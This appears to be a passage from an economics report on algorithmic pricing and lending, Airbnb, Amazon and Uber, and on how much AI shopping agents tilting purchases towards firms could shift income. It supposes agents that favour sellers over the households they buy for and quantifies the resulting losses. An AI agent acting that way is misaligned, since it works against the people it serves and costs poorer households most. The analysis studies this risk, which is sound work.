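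Black and Latino borrowers nonetheless paid significantly higher rates than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The same was true of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), another government body. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that the differences cost these borrowers more than $450 million a year.

The $450 million total is large because minority households owe so much mortgage debt. In a 2019 presentation of this research, Bartlett and colleagues calculated that one extra basis point would cost these households $160 million a year, so $450 million is equivalent to just under 3 basis points on all their mortgages.

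For mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap between what minority borrowers and other borrowers paid was about the same at online (fintech) lenders as at other lenders. The gap was smaller at fintech lenders for FHA mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015, and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. An earlier version of the research was more favourable to algorithms. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), reports a 40% smaller gap at fintech lenders and a total cost of $765 million a year. The published estimates replaced both figures.

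Other researchers dispute that fintech lenders have a racial gap at all. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021) reports on a study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute that found little or no racial difference in these lenders' terms after also adjusting for loan size. The adjustment could matter because much of the work of issuing a mortgage is the same whatever the loan's size, so a lender may need to charge a higher rate on a small loan. If so, people who buy cheaper homes still pay more per dollar borrowed, whatever their race.

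Upfront payments complicate the comparison further, since a borrower can often pay more upfront for a lower rate. The US housing regulator, FHFA, cites one study in which these payments fully explained a gap of 3 basis points on FHA loans. On conventional mortgages, however, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid both more upfront and higher rates.

The regulator's figures compare majority Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods with majority white ones. For similarly qualified borrowers, the gap on home-purchase loans peaked at 19 basis points in 2004 and averaged 8 between 2010 and 2021. It fell to 3 in 2022 and reversed slightly in 2023. Interest rates rose sharply over those two years, so lenders had fewer customers to compete for, and borrowers may have shopped around more carefully. Regulators had also stepped up enforcement. There is no sign that better algorithms caused the change, and the reversal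 may be temporary.

### Why would an algorithm keep the gap?

A loan officer may charge a Black borrower more out of prejudice. Software can remove that motive and still preserve the gap, because lenders profit from charging more to people who don't compare offers. According to the NBER summary, the results fit this explanation for both kinds of lender. They also fit lenders charging more where they face little competition, like the online shop that charged rural customers higher prices.

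Even a lender that treats all its own customers alike can contribute to a gap across the market. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) points out that minority borrowers are more likely to end up with high-interest lenders than other borrowers with the same credit scores. Suppose one bank charges everyone 6% and another charges everyone 8%. An audit of either bank would find no unequal treatment, but a group that mostly borrows from the second bank pays more. AI agents could help by checking more lenders, provided they don't send people back to the kind of lender they already use.

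Algorithms seem to have made approvals fairer. In the 2019 research that NBER summarises, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. A lender makes no profit by rejecting a customer whose loan is guaranteed, but it can profit by charging that customer more. This may explain why profit-seeking algorithms did more for approvals than for interest rates.

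### When the risk score is wrong

A lender whose loans aren't guaranteed has to predict who will default, and a wrong prediction can make the price too high or too low. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to 100 people and wants an 8% return. If it expects 12 of them to repay nothing, it needs $1,227 from each of the other 88. If only 10 default, it needed just $1,200 from each of the other 90. Those 90 borrowers have each overpaid by $27, and the lender earns 10.5% instead of 8%. An unusually high return on loans to one group is therefore a sign that the group paid too much for its risk.

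*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision, without using race or gender. The researchers used estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, and of gender based on first names.

Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So women paid more than their risk implied, and Black borrowers paid less.

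The most likely cause is an inaccurate risk score. The platform didn't share its score, so Coots and colleagues built their own from the same data. Their score overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often Black borrowers would. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

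Differences in shopping behaviour could have produced similar results. If men and Black borrowers were better at turning down expensive offers, the loans they accepted would earn the lender less. To test this, the researchers used a separate set of applications from 2021 to 2023 and estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The gaps remained, so shopping probably doesn't explain them. These estimates are less certain than the measured returns because they rely on predicting how loans that were never made would have turned out.

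Coots and colleagues could correct the score by adding race and gender to the model. But this would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while raising the approval rate for women by 1.5 points. US law also forbids lenders from using either characteristic. Lenders that ignore race and gender can therefore misprice risk for some groups, and correcting this may require them to treat applicants differently based on those characteristics.

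The result for Black borrowers is the opposite of the one in mortgages, but the two are compatible. A lender can add a markup to a guaranteed mortgage without worrying about default, but it bears the losses on a personal loan, so errors in predicting those losses affect the price. Neither study measured income or wealth, and the second covers only people who got a loan from a single lender. If that platform had wrongly refused half of its Black applicants but priced the rest correctly, the returns would have looked fair.

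### Measuring access and terms separately

Suppose loan officers approve 80 of 100 applicants from a poor neighbourhood for $300,000 mortgages at 6%. Software then approves the same 80 at 6.05%, along with ten riskier applicants at 7%. A study of approvals would show an improvement, since ten more families can buy a home, but one of interest rates would show that the average had risen by 0.16 percentage points.

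Both would be right, but the second would exaggerate the harm. The original 80 borrowers pay only 0.05 points more, and most of the rise in the average comes from the ten who previously had no loan. To measure the change in terms, a researcher has to compare people who would have been approved either way. Those 80 borrowers each pay about $150 a year more, or $12,000 in total. For the neighbourhood as a whole to gain, the ten new borrowers would need to benefit from having a mortgage by an average of more than $1,200 a year each, after its costs.

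The same distinction matters for a household that gets its first AI agent. If a neutral agent would save it 5% on its purchases, but the free one it uses favours sellers and reduces that saving by 2 percentage points, the household still saves 3%. It is better off than it was without an agent, but it will probably never notice the 2% it loses compared with using a neutral one.

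## What have platforms' algorithms done to the incomes of sellers and workers?

Platforms' algorithms have left some groups earning less than others even when the same rule applied to everyone, and platforms have sometimes gained while their workers lost. Airbnb's pricing tool closed most of the revenue gap between Black and white hosts who used it, but the gap between all Black and white hosts grew. At Uber, men earned about 7% more than women under a pay formula that ignored gender. After Uber began setting fares and pay separately for each trip in the UK, most drivers in one study earned less per hour, while the company kept more.

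### Dividing money without bargaining

Platforms such as Airbnb, Uber and Amazon decide which offers customers see first, who gets which job and what share of the payment the platform keeps. They often suggest or set the price too, and they rarely bargain with the people who earn money through them.

Suppose a potter sells 100 mugs a month through an online marketplace at $20 each. Each mug costs her $8 to make and the marketplace takes a 15% commission, or $3, so she earns $900 a month. If the marketplace raises its commission to 17%, she earns $40 a month less. If it instead moves her mugs down the search results and she sells 20 fewer a month at the same price and commission, she earns $180 less. She would notice the higher commission on her next statement, but might attribute the lost sales to a slow month.

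When a marketplace ranks a mug seller lower, the customers she loses probably buy someone else's mugs, so the change mostly moves income from one seller to another. A marketplace that sells its own mugs has a reason to make this change. Favouring one's own products in this way is called self-preferencing.

Amazon appears to have favored its own brands in search results. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw when they searched. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features, and the advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying for a sponsored listing. Amazon's products might still have ranked higher because they were better in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

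*Amazon Self-Preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) provides a better test. In September 2023, the European Commission brought Amazon under a law that forbids large platforms from favouring their own products. Soon afterwards, the advantage of Amazon's brands in search results fell from about 30 positions to about 20, while the positions of other major brands did not change. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become worse at the same time, so at least part of their earlier advantage probably came from Amazon favouring them. Neither study measured how much income other sellers lost. Small sellers may well have lost the most relative to their sales, since they have less money to pay for higher placement, but this is conjecture.

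### Smart pricing at Airbnb

In November 2015, Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a free tool that sets a property's nightly price according to its features, the season and demand. Hosts choose whether to use it and can set a minimum price. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) compared how revenue changed for hosts who adopted the tool and hosts who didn't. The study followed 9,396 randomly selected properties, mainly in seven large American cities, from July 2015 to August 2017 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, 2021). During that time, 2,118 hosts adopted the tool. The researchers inferred hosts' race from their profile photos.

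Before the tool was available, Black and white hosts charged similar prices for similar properties, but Black hosts got 20% fewer bookings. White hosts earned $12.16 a day more, after adjustment for differences in hosts, properties and locations. The researchers attribute the difference in bookings to racial bias among guests.

The tool lowered its users' prices by 5.7% on average and raised their daily revenue by 8.6%. According to the Rotman School of Management, where Mehta teaches, Black hosts who adopted it earned an extra $13.92 a night and white hosts an extra $5.22. The difference of $8.70 is about 71% of the original gap between the two groups.

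The study found that Black hosts gained more because a lower price brought them more additional bookings than it brought white hosts. In an invented example, two hosts each charge $100 a night, and the white host fills 50% of nights while the Black host fills 40%, so they earn an average of $50 and $40 a night. Both then cut the price to $94. If the white host now fills 56% of nights and the Black host 50%, they earn about $53 and $47, and the gap between them falls from $10 to about $6.

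The algorithm set similar prices for similar properties regardless of the host's race, but those prices probably suited white hosts better. If guests respond more strongly to a Black host's price, that host's most profitable price differs from a white host's. White hosts have 80% of Airbnb's properties and Black hosts have 9%, according to a summary of Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues' *AI can help address inequity* (2021), so an algorithm that ignores race and learns a single price from everyone's bookings ends up closer to the best price for white hosts. The lending algorithm that ignored gender overcharged women for a similar reason.

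### Why did the gap among all hosts grow?

Black hosts were 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool. Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* (2021) reports that white hosts earned $19.80 a day more than Black hosts before the tool and $23.70 more afterwards, a 20% increase in the gap. Both figures are larger than the $12.16 gap, presumably because they don't adjust for differences in property and location.

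A tool can narrow a gap among its users and still widen it overall if too few of the people it helps most decide to use it. Suppose 25 of 100 white hosts adopt the tool and gain $5.22 a day each, while only five of 100 Black hosts adopt it and gain $13.92 a day each. The average gain is then $1.31 across all the white hosts and $0.70 across all the Black hosts. The overall gap grows by 61 cents a day, even though the tool has removed most of the gap among users.

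But the difference in adoption at Airbnb wasn't that large. Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, so about 15 of the 100 would use it. The average gain across all 100 would be $2.09, and the overall gap would shrink by 78 cents. Black hosts would have to be at least 63% less likely to adopt for the gap to grow. The researchers blame low adoption for the wider gap, but low adoption alone can't explain the full $3.90 increase.

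Hosts without the tool may also have lost bookings to those who had cut their prices, and Black hosts were less likely than white hosts to have the tool. Tech Brew describes non-adopters as at a major disadvantage. But if all non-adopters lost the same amount, each would have to have lost about $47 a day to explain the wider gap between Black and white hosts, and that is probably most of what a typical host earned. So either Black non-adopters lost much more than white ones, or something other than the tool widened the gap. The evidence that the gap narrowed among users is stronger, although it too depends on comparing hosts who chose the tool with hosts who didn't.

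Mehta reports in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?* that Black hosts adopted the tool less than white hosts at every socioeconomic level, and that adoption was lowest among Black hosts in the top socioeconomic quarter. Only Black hosts in the lower three quarters stood to earn more from the tool, so it could have narrowed earnings gaps between classes as well as races if more of them had used it.

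Airbnb told Tech Brew that it created Smart Pricing partly to reduce the difference in earnings between Black and white hosts, but it had not tracked whether the tool did so. It also said that the number of American listings using the tool had grown by more than 50% in three years, and that it planned to examine usage by hosts' perceived race. Airbnb takes a percentage of each booking, so it gains when hosts earn more, unless the extra bookings would otherwise have gone to other Airbnb hosts.

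### One pay formula, unequal pay

Ride-hailing shows that a pay rule can produce unequal earnings even when it applies to everyone. Uber originally paid drivers by the time and distance of each trip, regardless of gender. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) still found a gap of roughly 7% between men's and women's earnings among more than a million American drivers. One of the researchers, Jonathan Hall, worked for Uber.

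They attribute the whole gap to three differences between drivers. Drivers learn to earn more with experience on the platform, and men had more experience. Men and women also worked in different places, mostly because of where they lived and partly because of safety. Men also drove faster. If a formula pays $1.50 a mile, a driver who averages 20 miles an hour with passengers earns $30 for each hour on a trip, while one who averages 21 earns $31.50.

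There is no sign that Uber's software singled out women, but its pay formula still determined which differences between drivers affected their pay. If Uber had paid only for time, driving faster would not have raised drivers' earnings per hour with passengers. An auditor who checked only whether the formula used gender would have missed the pay gap. Differences in how well people instruct their AI agents could have a similar effect.

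### Uber's pay after dynamic pricing

Before Uber began introducing dynamic pricing in the UK in early 2023, it kept 25% of each fare, so drivers earned more when passengers paid more. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's share can therefore vary by trip, and the app no longer shows drivers what the passenger paid.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, using data on 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The drivers had used their legal right to get a copy of their data from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers.

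| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They don't account for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14% if waiting time counts as work and by only 3% if it doesn't, so drivers lost out mainly because they waited longer for jobs. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so it can add drivers at very little cost. The longer waits may therefore be due to recruitment rather than the new algorithm.

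Uber's income per hour rose by 38%, even though its share of each fare still averaged 25%, because it took a larger share of expensive trips. A driver who saw only the average percentage would not notice the change. For example, if one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40, Uber would have received £2.50 and £10 when it kept 25% of every fare, or £12.50 in total. If it now keeps 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its share still averages 25%, but it receives £1 and £16, or £17 in total, which is 36% more.

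The 38% probably overstates Uber's gain. Binns and colleagues compare a period from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with one from March 2023 to October 2024. They mention adjusting for inflation only when discussing pay. If they didn't adjust the 38%, the real increase was nearer 15%, because British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods. The figure also isn't profit, because it leaves out Uber's costs other than drivers' pay.

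Of 114 drivers with records throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 could not usefully predict pay in 2023. One trained on 2023 trips worked well for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

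Uber rejects the findings, and its spokesperson told TaxiPoint that the company did not recognise the figures (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). According to Uber, its British drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and each receives a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. Uber could settle much of the dispute by publishing hourly pay for all its drivers, with waiting time counted in the hours.

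But the study has serious limits. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and the 258 in the sample had signed up with a campaign group, so they may have been more dissatisfied than most. The study also had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The evidence that Uber's share now varies between trips is much stronger, because it comes from Uber's own records and the share couldn't vary under the old fixed commission.

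### Do algorithms pay workers what they will accept?

A platform that can pay each driver differently could offer less to those who would accept less. Suppose a passenger pays £20 for a trip that one driver would do for £8 and another for £12. If the platform must offer both drivers the same amount and wants both to be willing, it pays £12 and keeps £8. If it can vary the offer and knows the first driver's minimum, it can pay that driver £8 and keep £12.

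Personalised pay is more likely to be regressive than personalised pricing. Platforms may pay workers with little money less because they can't afford to refuse the job, whereas shoppers in the same position may get a discount because a high price would drive them away.

There is good evidence that Uber tailors its offers to drivers. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, which would help both sides, but it could also mean sending badly paid trips to drivers who rarely refuse.

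The evidence for the second interpretation is weaker. *Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm*, published by GPA, an association for payroll professionals, reports that unions warned in 2023 that the technology could target drivers according to their willingness to accept lower fares. The legal scholar Veena Dubal, who has interviewed many drivers, argues that companies already use personal data to pay people different amounts for similar work. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, also draws on workers' accounts to argue that dynamic pay lowers earnings. But drivers usually can't see what someone else would have been offered for the same trip. Patents are also inconclusive evidence, since companies often patent methods they never use.

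The Oxford data don't show lower pay for drivers who accept more trips. Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to have slightly higher acceptance rates. Drivers who accept more trips could still be offered less for each one, because they spend less time waiting, which could keep their hourly pay up. Some drivers also suspected that the app sent them fewer jobs after they refused one. If they were right, drivers would have less freedom to hold out for better pay. Testing whether drivers who accept more trips are offered less would require comparing what different drivers were offered for the same trip at the same moment.

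Such records may come out in court. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reports that the organisation accuses Uber of using a pay-setting system that breaches privacy law and pushes down earnings. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the claimed loss for affected UK drivers averages £5,300 a year since 2021. Dynamic pricing can't account for all of the alleged loss, because it reached the UK only in 2023.

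## How large a shift could small tilts add up to?

If AI agents handled $5 trillion of American consumer spending a year and tilted it towards firms by 1%, the poorer half of households would lose about $14.5 billion, or $210 each. That would hardly change standard measures of inequality. A noticeable change would take a much larger tilt, or agents that handle most of what people buy. These figures are hypothetical calculations, and agents today handle far less than $5 trillion of spending a year.

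### Why a tilt outgrows bad luck

Suppose a household's agent makes 1,000 purchases of $30 each. A consistent tilt adds 1%, or $0.30, to what it pays each time, and random error typically moves the price $3 up or down. On any one purchase, the random error is typically ten times as large as the tilt.

A tilt of $0.30 per purchase always goes in the same direction, so after *n* purchases it has cost $0.30 × *n*. Random errors, typically $3 per purchase, partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the typical errors) add, so the typical total is √(*n* × 3²), or $3 × √*n*.

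| Purchases | Total tilt | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.30 | $3 |
| 10 | $3 | $9 |
| 100 | $30 | $30 |
| 1,000 | $300 | $95 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $300 |

A 1% tilt equals luck after 100 purchases. The average American household spent $6,491 on groceries in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). At $30 a purchase, that is 216 purchases a year, so the tilt would overtake luck in less than six months. A 0.1% tilt would equal luck only after 10,000 purchases, because a tilt one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many.

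For rare purchases, luck affects a household more than a tilt does. Someone who buys a $30,000 car through an agent might lose $300 to a 1% tilt and gain or lose $3,000 by chance, and may buy too few cars in a lifetime for that luck to even out. But if a million people each buy one car, the tilt costs them $300 million in total, while their chance gains and losses typically net out to only $3 million.

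### Errors that many people share

That last figure assumes that one buyer's error has nothing to do with another's. If the buyers use the same model, this may be wrong. Suppose a million people each buy a $30 item through an agent that is typically off by $3. The typical size of their average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

Here σ is the typical individual error ($3), *N* is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. When ρ is 0, the average error is about a third of a cent. When ρ is 0.01, it rises to 30 cents, as large as the 1% tilt, and adding more people doesn't reduce it.

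People who shop for themselves make mistakes for different reasons, such as tiredness or brand loyalty. If they all delegate to a few models, a quirk in one model affects all its users at once, and it can move money even if nobody intended it to.

Some evidence suggests that agents from different companies make similar choices. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports on tests of four agents with 1,270 prompts and 11,307 completed runs. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent also chose it 73% of the time, and all four agreed on the top product in nearly a quarter of cases. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a company called The Prompting Company released the study in a newsletter about how to sell to agents.

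The agents' agreement may not be a shared error, since four careful human shoppers might also pick the same hairdryer if it was the best one, and the article gives no human comparison. The overlap also depended on how vague the request was. When the agents were asked to choose between two hairdryers, they picked the cheaper Shark over the Dyson in 91% of cases, but they picked the Dyson in 88% of cases when the user needed a hairdryer every day. People who tell their agents more about what they need may therefore share fewer errors.

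One result suggests a shared preference that could cost buyers money. In 275 comparisons between a cheaper seller and a more expensive but more trusted one, the agents recommended the trusted seller 72% of the time, and discounts below 10% didn't change their choice. If most agents behave like this, a trusted shop could charge a few percent more than its rivals without losing customers. Some of that premium may be worth paying for reliable delivery and returns, so we can't count all of it as a tilt.

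Priyanshu and colleagues likewise found similar wealth-based steering across different companies' models. Shops can also reduce the variety of agents by blocking some. In Andreessen Horowitz's checkout tests on Amazon, Grok Bot reached the cart in every run and the other three agents never did, so any quirk in Grok Bot's behavior would have affected every agent purchase there.

Even when all agents share a quirk, its effects can cancel out across products. If every agent overpays for kettles and underpays for toasters, money moves from toaster makers to kettle makers, but households that buy both lose little. For the poorer half of a country to lose a noticeable amount, agents would have to overpay for most of what those households buy.

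### Who pays and who collects

Consider the case where they do, and agents favour firms over all consumers equally. Households lose money as shoppers, but some of them get it back as shareholders. The net gain of any group is

(its share of profits − its share of mediated spending) × *T*

where *T* is the total amount transferred. If agents handle $5 trillion of spending with a tilt of 1%, *T* is $50 billion. Suppose the poorer half of households does 30% of the spending and receives 1% of the profits. It pays $15 billion and gets back $0.5 billion, for a net loss of $14.5 billion. Divided among 69 million households, that is about $210 each.

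These shares are close to the official ones. In the 2025 spending survey, which covers 138 million households, the poorest two fifths did 22% of the spending and the middle fifth did 17%. The poorer half of the middle fifth did slightly less than half of that 17%, which brings the share for the bottom half of households to about 30%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Deciles of income before taxes*, which divides households more finely but dates from 2022, also gives 30%.

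For profits, the nearest official measure is share ownership. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1% of these assets in early 2026. The next 40% held 11.6%, which leaves 87.3% for the top tenth. With these figures and the same $50 billion, the rule gives the following results:

| Households | Share of spending | Share of profits | Net change | Per household |
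|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 30% | 1.1% | −$14.5 billion | −$210 |
| Next 40% | 47% | 11.6% | −$17.7 billion | −$320 |
| Top tenth | 23% | 87.3% | +$32.2 billion | +$2,330 |

Households between the middle and the top tenth would lose even more in dollars than the bottom half, because they spend a lot and own relatively few shares.

The poorest households lose the most relative to their income. Before any profits come back, the poorest fifth would pay $168 per household, or 0.9% of their average pre-tax income of $18,125. The richest fifth would pay $706, or 0.25% of their average of $286,188. The 0.9% figure is probably too high. The poorest fifth report spending twice their income, and *The Polarization of Personal Saving* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2024) argues that surveys probably miss a significant part of the income of people who spend much more than they seem to earn.

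### How much the answer depends on the data

The table's spending figures rank households by income, but its ownership figures rank them by wealth. A retired couple with a small pension and a large portfolio is in the bottom half by income and the top half by wealth, so the bottom half by income probably owns more than 1.1% of shares.

Pensions also give people a stake in profits, which figures for direct share ownership leave out. The bottom half by wealth held 5.2% of the money in pensions whose value depends on investments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*. It held 2.7% of traditional pensions (Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*), but these promise an income that extra profits don't normally raise. Even if the bottom half received 5.2% of all profits, its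 loss would fall only from $210 to $180 per household.

The bottom half's share of spending matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. Gindelsky and Martin scaled survey data up to match the national accounts and ranked households by disposable income, adjusted for household size. They found that the bottom half did about 33% of the spending in 2017, which would raise the loss to $230 per household. But CBS News reports an estimate by the economist Mark Zandi that the top tenth of earners did nearly half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, about twice their share in the government survey. If that is right and the other households divide the rest in the same proportions as before, the bottom half does only about 20% of the spending and loses about $140 per household.

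How much of any tilt falls on poorer people depends on the bottom half's share of *mediated* spending, and so on what people let agents buy. In the 2022 survey, the bottom half accounted for 37% of spending on groceries but 28% of spending on meals out. In the data that Andreessen Horowitz used, travel made up the largest share of agent spending. If richer households travel more and adopt agents sooner, the bottom half's share of mediated spending is now probably well below 30%, and poorer people would bear less of any tilt. That share would rise if agents took over weekly grocery shopping.

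Foreign shareholders hardly affect the bottom half's loss, but they change who gains from it. Rim (2025), citing Federal Reserve data, reports that foreigners owned 18% of US shares at the end of 2024. An analysis listed on the Tax Policy Center's *corporate equity* page put the figure at about 40% in 2019, presumably because it counted different kinds of holding. If foreign ownership reduced every American shareholder's portion of the profits by the same percentage, the top half's combined gain would fall from $14.5 billion to $5.5 billion at 18% foreign ownership. At 40%, the top half would lose $5.3 billion overall, although the top tenth would still gain.

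### What is measured and what is assumed

The biggest uncertainties are about AI agents, not households. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* puts Americans' spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, so $5 trillion would be 22% of the total.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumer spending | $22.3 trillion | Official data |
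| Bottom half's share of all spending | 30% | Official survey |
| Bottom half's share of share ownership | 1.1% | Official data, ranked by wealth |
| Mediated spending | $5 trillion | Assumption |
| Tilt towards firms | 1% | Assumption |
| Part of the tilt that reaches shareholders | All of it | Assumption |
| How households divide mediated spending | Same as all spending | Assumption |

The $5 trillion is hundreds of times more than agents handle now. Amazon reported that its shopping assistant was bringing in nearly $12 billion a year in additional sales in 2025, though people presumably completed most of those purchases themselves. A 1% tilt on that amount would cost the bottom half about 50 cents per household.

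The 1% tilt is in the range of some tilts measured in experiments. In one set of simulated negotiations, for example, weak agents cost buyers 1% to 2%. But those experiments compared one agent or user with another, and none measured how far agents as a whole favour firms over consumers. Some of the money firms gained would also go to taxes and wages, and competition might return some to shoppers through lower prices.

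The results scale in proportion to the assumptions. If agents handle $1 trillion with a tilt of half a percent, the dollar amounts are one-tenth as large.

### Would it show up in inequality statistics?

The Gini coefficient is the most common measure of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has all of it. For two groups, ignoring inequality within each, it equals the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of income. In the 2025 survey, the bottom half of households had roughly 18% of pre-tax income, so the two-group Gini is about 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32.

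US national income was $25.5 trillion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income*. A loss of $14.5 billion is 0.06% of that. If the money goes to the top half, the bottom half's share falls by 0.0006 and the two-group Gini rises by the same amount.

This understates the change, because the two-group version misses what happens within the top half, where the top tenth gains from everyone else. With three groups, the formula becomes

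*G* = 0.9 − 1.4*a* − 0.5*b*

where *a* is the bottom half's share of income and *b* is the share of the next 40%. The losses in the table above would lower *a* by 0.0006 and *b* by 0.0007, so *G* would rise by about 0.0011, almost twice as much.

Both estimated increases in the Gini coefficient are small. Gindelsky and Martin report a Gini of 0.411 for disposable income in 2017. It fell by 0.017 between 2019 and 2021, largely because of pandemic aid such as stimulus payments and higher unemployment benefits. That drop is about 15 times the larger of the two estimated increases.

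However, millions of people could lose an amount they would care about without any visible change in national statistics such as the Gini. An annual loss of $210, for example, equals more than a week and a half of groceries for the average household.

To raise the Gini by 0.01, which would be noticeable, the total transfer would have to be about $880 billion a year with two groups or $440 billion with three. The tilt this requires depends on how much agents buy:

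| Mediated spending | Tilt needed, two groups | Tilt needed, three groups |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 18% | 9% |
| $11.2 trillion (half of consumer spending) | 8% | 4% |
| $22.3 trillion (all consumer spending) | 4% | 2% |

A tilt of 18% on ordinary purchases isn't plausible, since people would notice. A 2% tilt is plausible, but the last row describes a world in which agents buy everything, which is impossible because the official total includes things nobody shops for. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures*, these include medical care that others pay for on a household's behalf and the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. The middle row may be the most extreme case worth taking seriously, and it would still require agents to take an average of 4% from shoppers across half of all consumer spending without competitors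 or regulators stopping them.

These are single-year effects and leave out gains that compound, such as returns on the extra money people invest.

### When richer and poorer shoppers pay different prices

An agent could also favour some consumers over others, and the evidence so far is mixed on whether this helps or hurts richer people. They pay more when agents steer them towards more expensive options, but less when they have better agents than poorer people do.

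Suppose that the richer half of households pays 1% more than the poorer half for the same things, and that sellers earn the same in total as they would with equal prices. Out of $5 trillion of mediated spending, the richer half spends $3.5 trillion and the poorer half $1.5 trillion. The richer half then pays about 0.3% more than the equal price and the poorer half about 0.7% less, so that the extra $10.5 billion from one group covers the discount for the other. In general, the transfer is

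*m* × (1 − *m*) × *d* × *M*

where *m* is the poorer half's share of mediated spending, *d* is the price gap and *M* is total mediated spending. With *m* = 0.3 and *d* = 1%, each poorer household gains about $150 a year, and the two-group Gini falls by 0.0004.

The same formula, with the sign reversed, describes an advantage for the rich. If better agents got the richer half 2% lower prices, and sellers made up the difference by charging everyone else more, the poorer half would lose $21 billion, or about $300 per household, and the Gini would rise by 0.0008. Moving the Gini by 0.01 in either direction would take a price gap of about 24% if agents handled $5 trillion of spending, or 5% if they handled all consumer spending.

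These calculations assume that one group of shoppers pays for the other's discount. If sellers keep the money instead, charging richer shoppers more can increase inequality, because it moves money from the moderately well off to the very rich. Suppose the richer half pays 1% extra, which comes to $35 billion, and poorer shoppers pay the same as before. The poorer half gains only $0.4 billion, as shareholders. The top tenth pays $11.5 billion extra but gets back $30.6 billion in profits, while the rest of the richer half pays $23.5 billion and gets back $4.1 billion. The three-group Gini rises by about 0.0004. If the extra charge fell only on the top tenth, most of it would return to them as profits.

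We can't tell how large *d* is from the gaps that Priyanshu and colleagues measured, because the richer users were also shown better flights and insurance.

The two kinds of tilt can also occur together. A 1% tilt towards firms costs the poorer half $14.5 billion, and a 1% price gap in their favour, paid for by richer shoppers, returns $10.5 billion of that. A gap of about 1.4% would cancel the loss. If a 1% gap favoured the rich instead, the poorer half would lose $25 billion in total, or about $360 per household.

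## Could small tilts compound into concentrated wealth?

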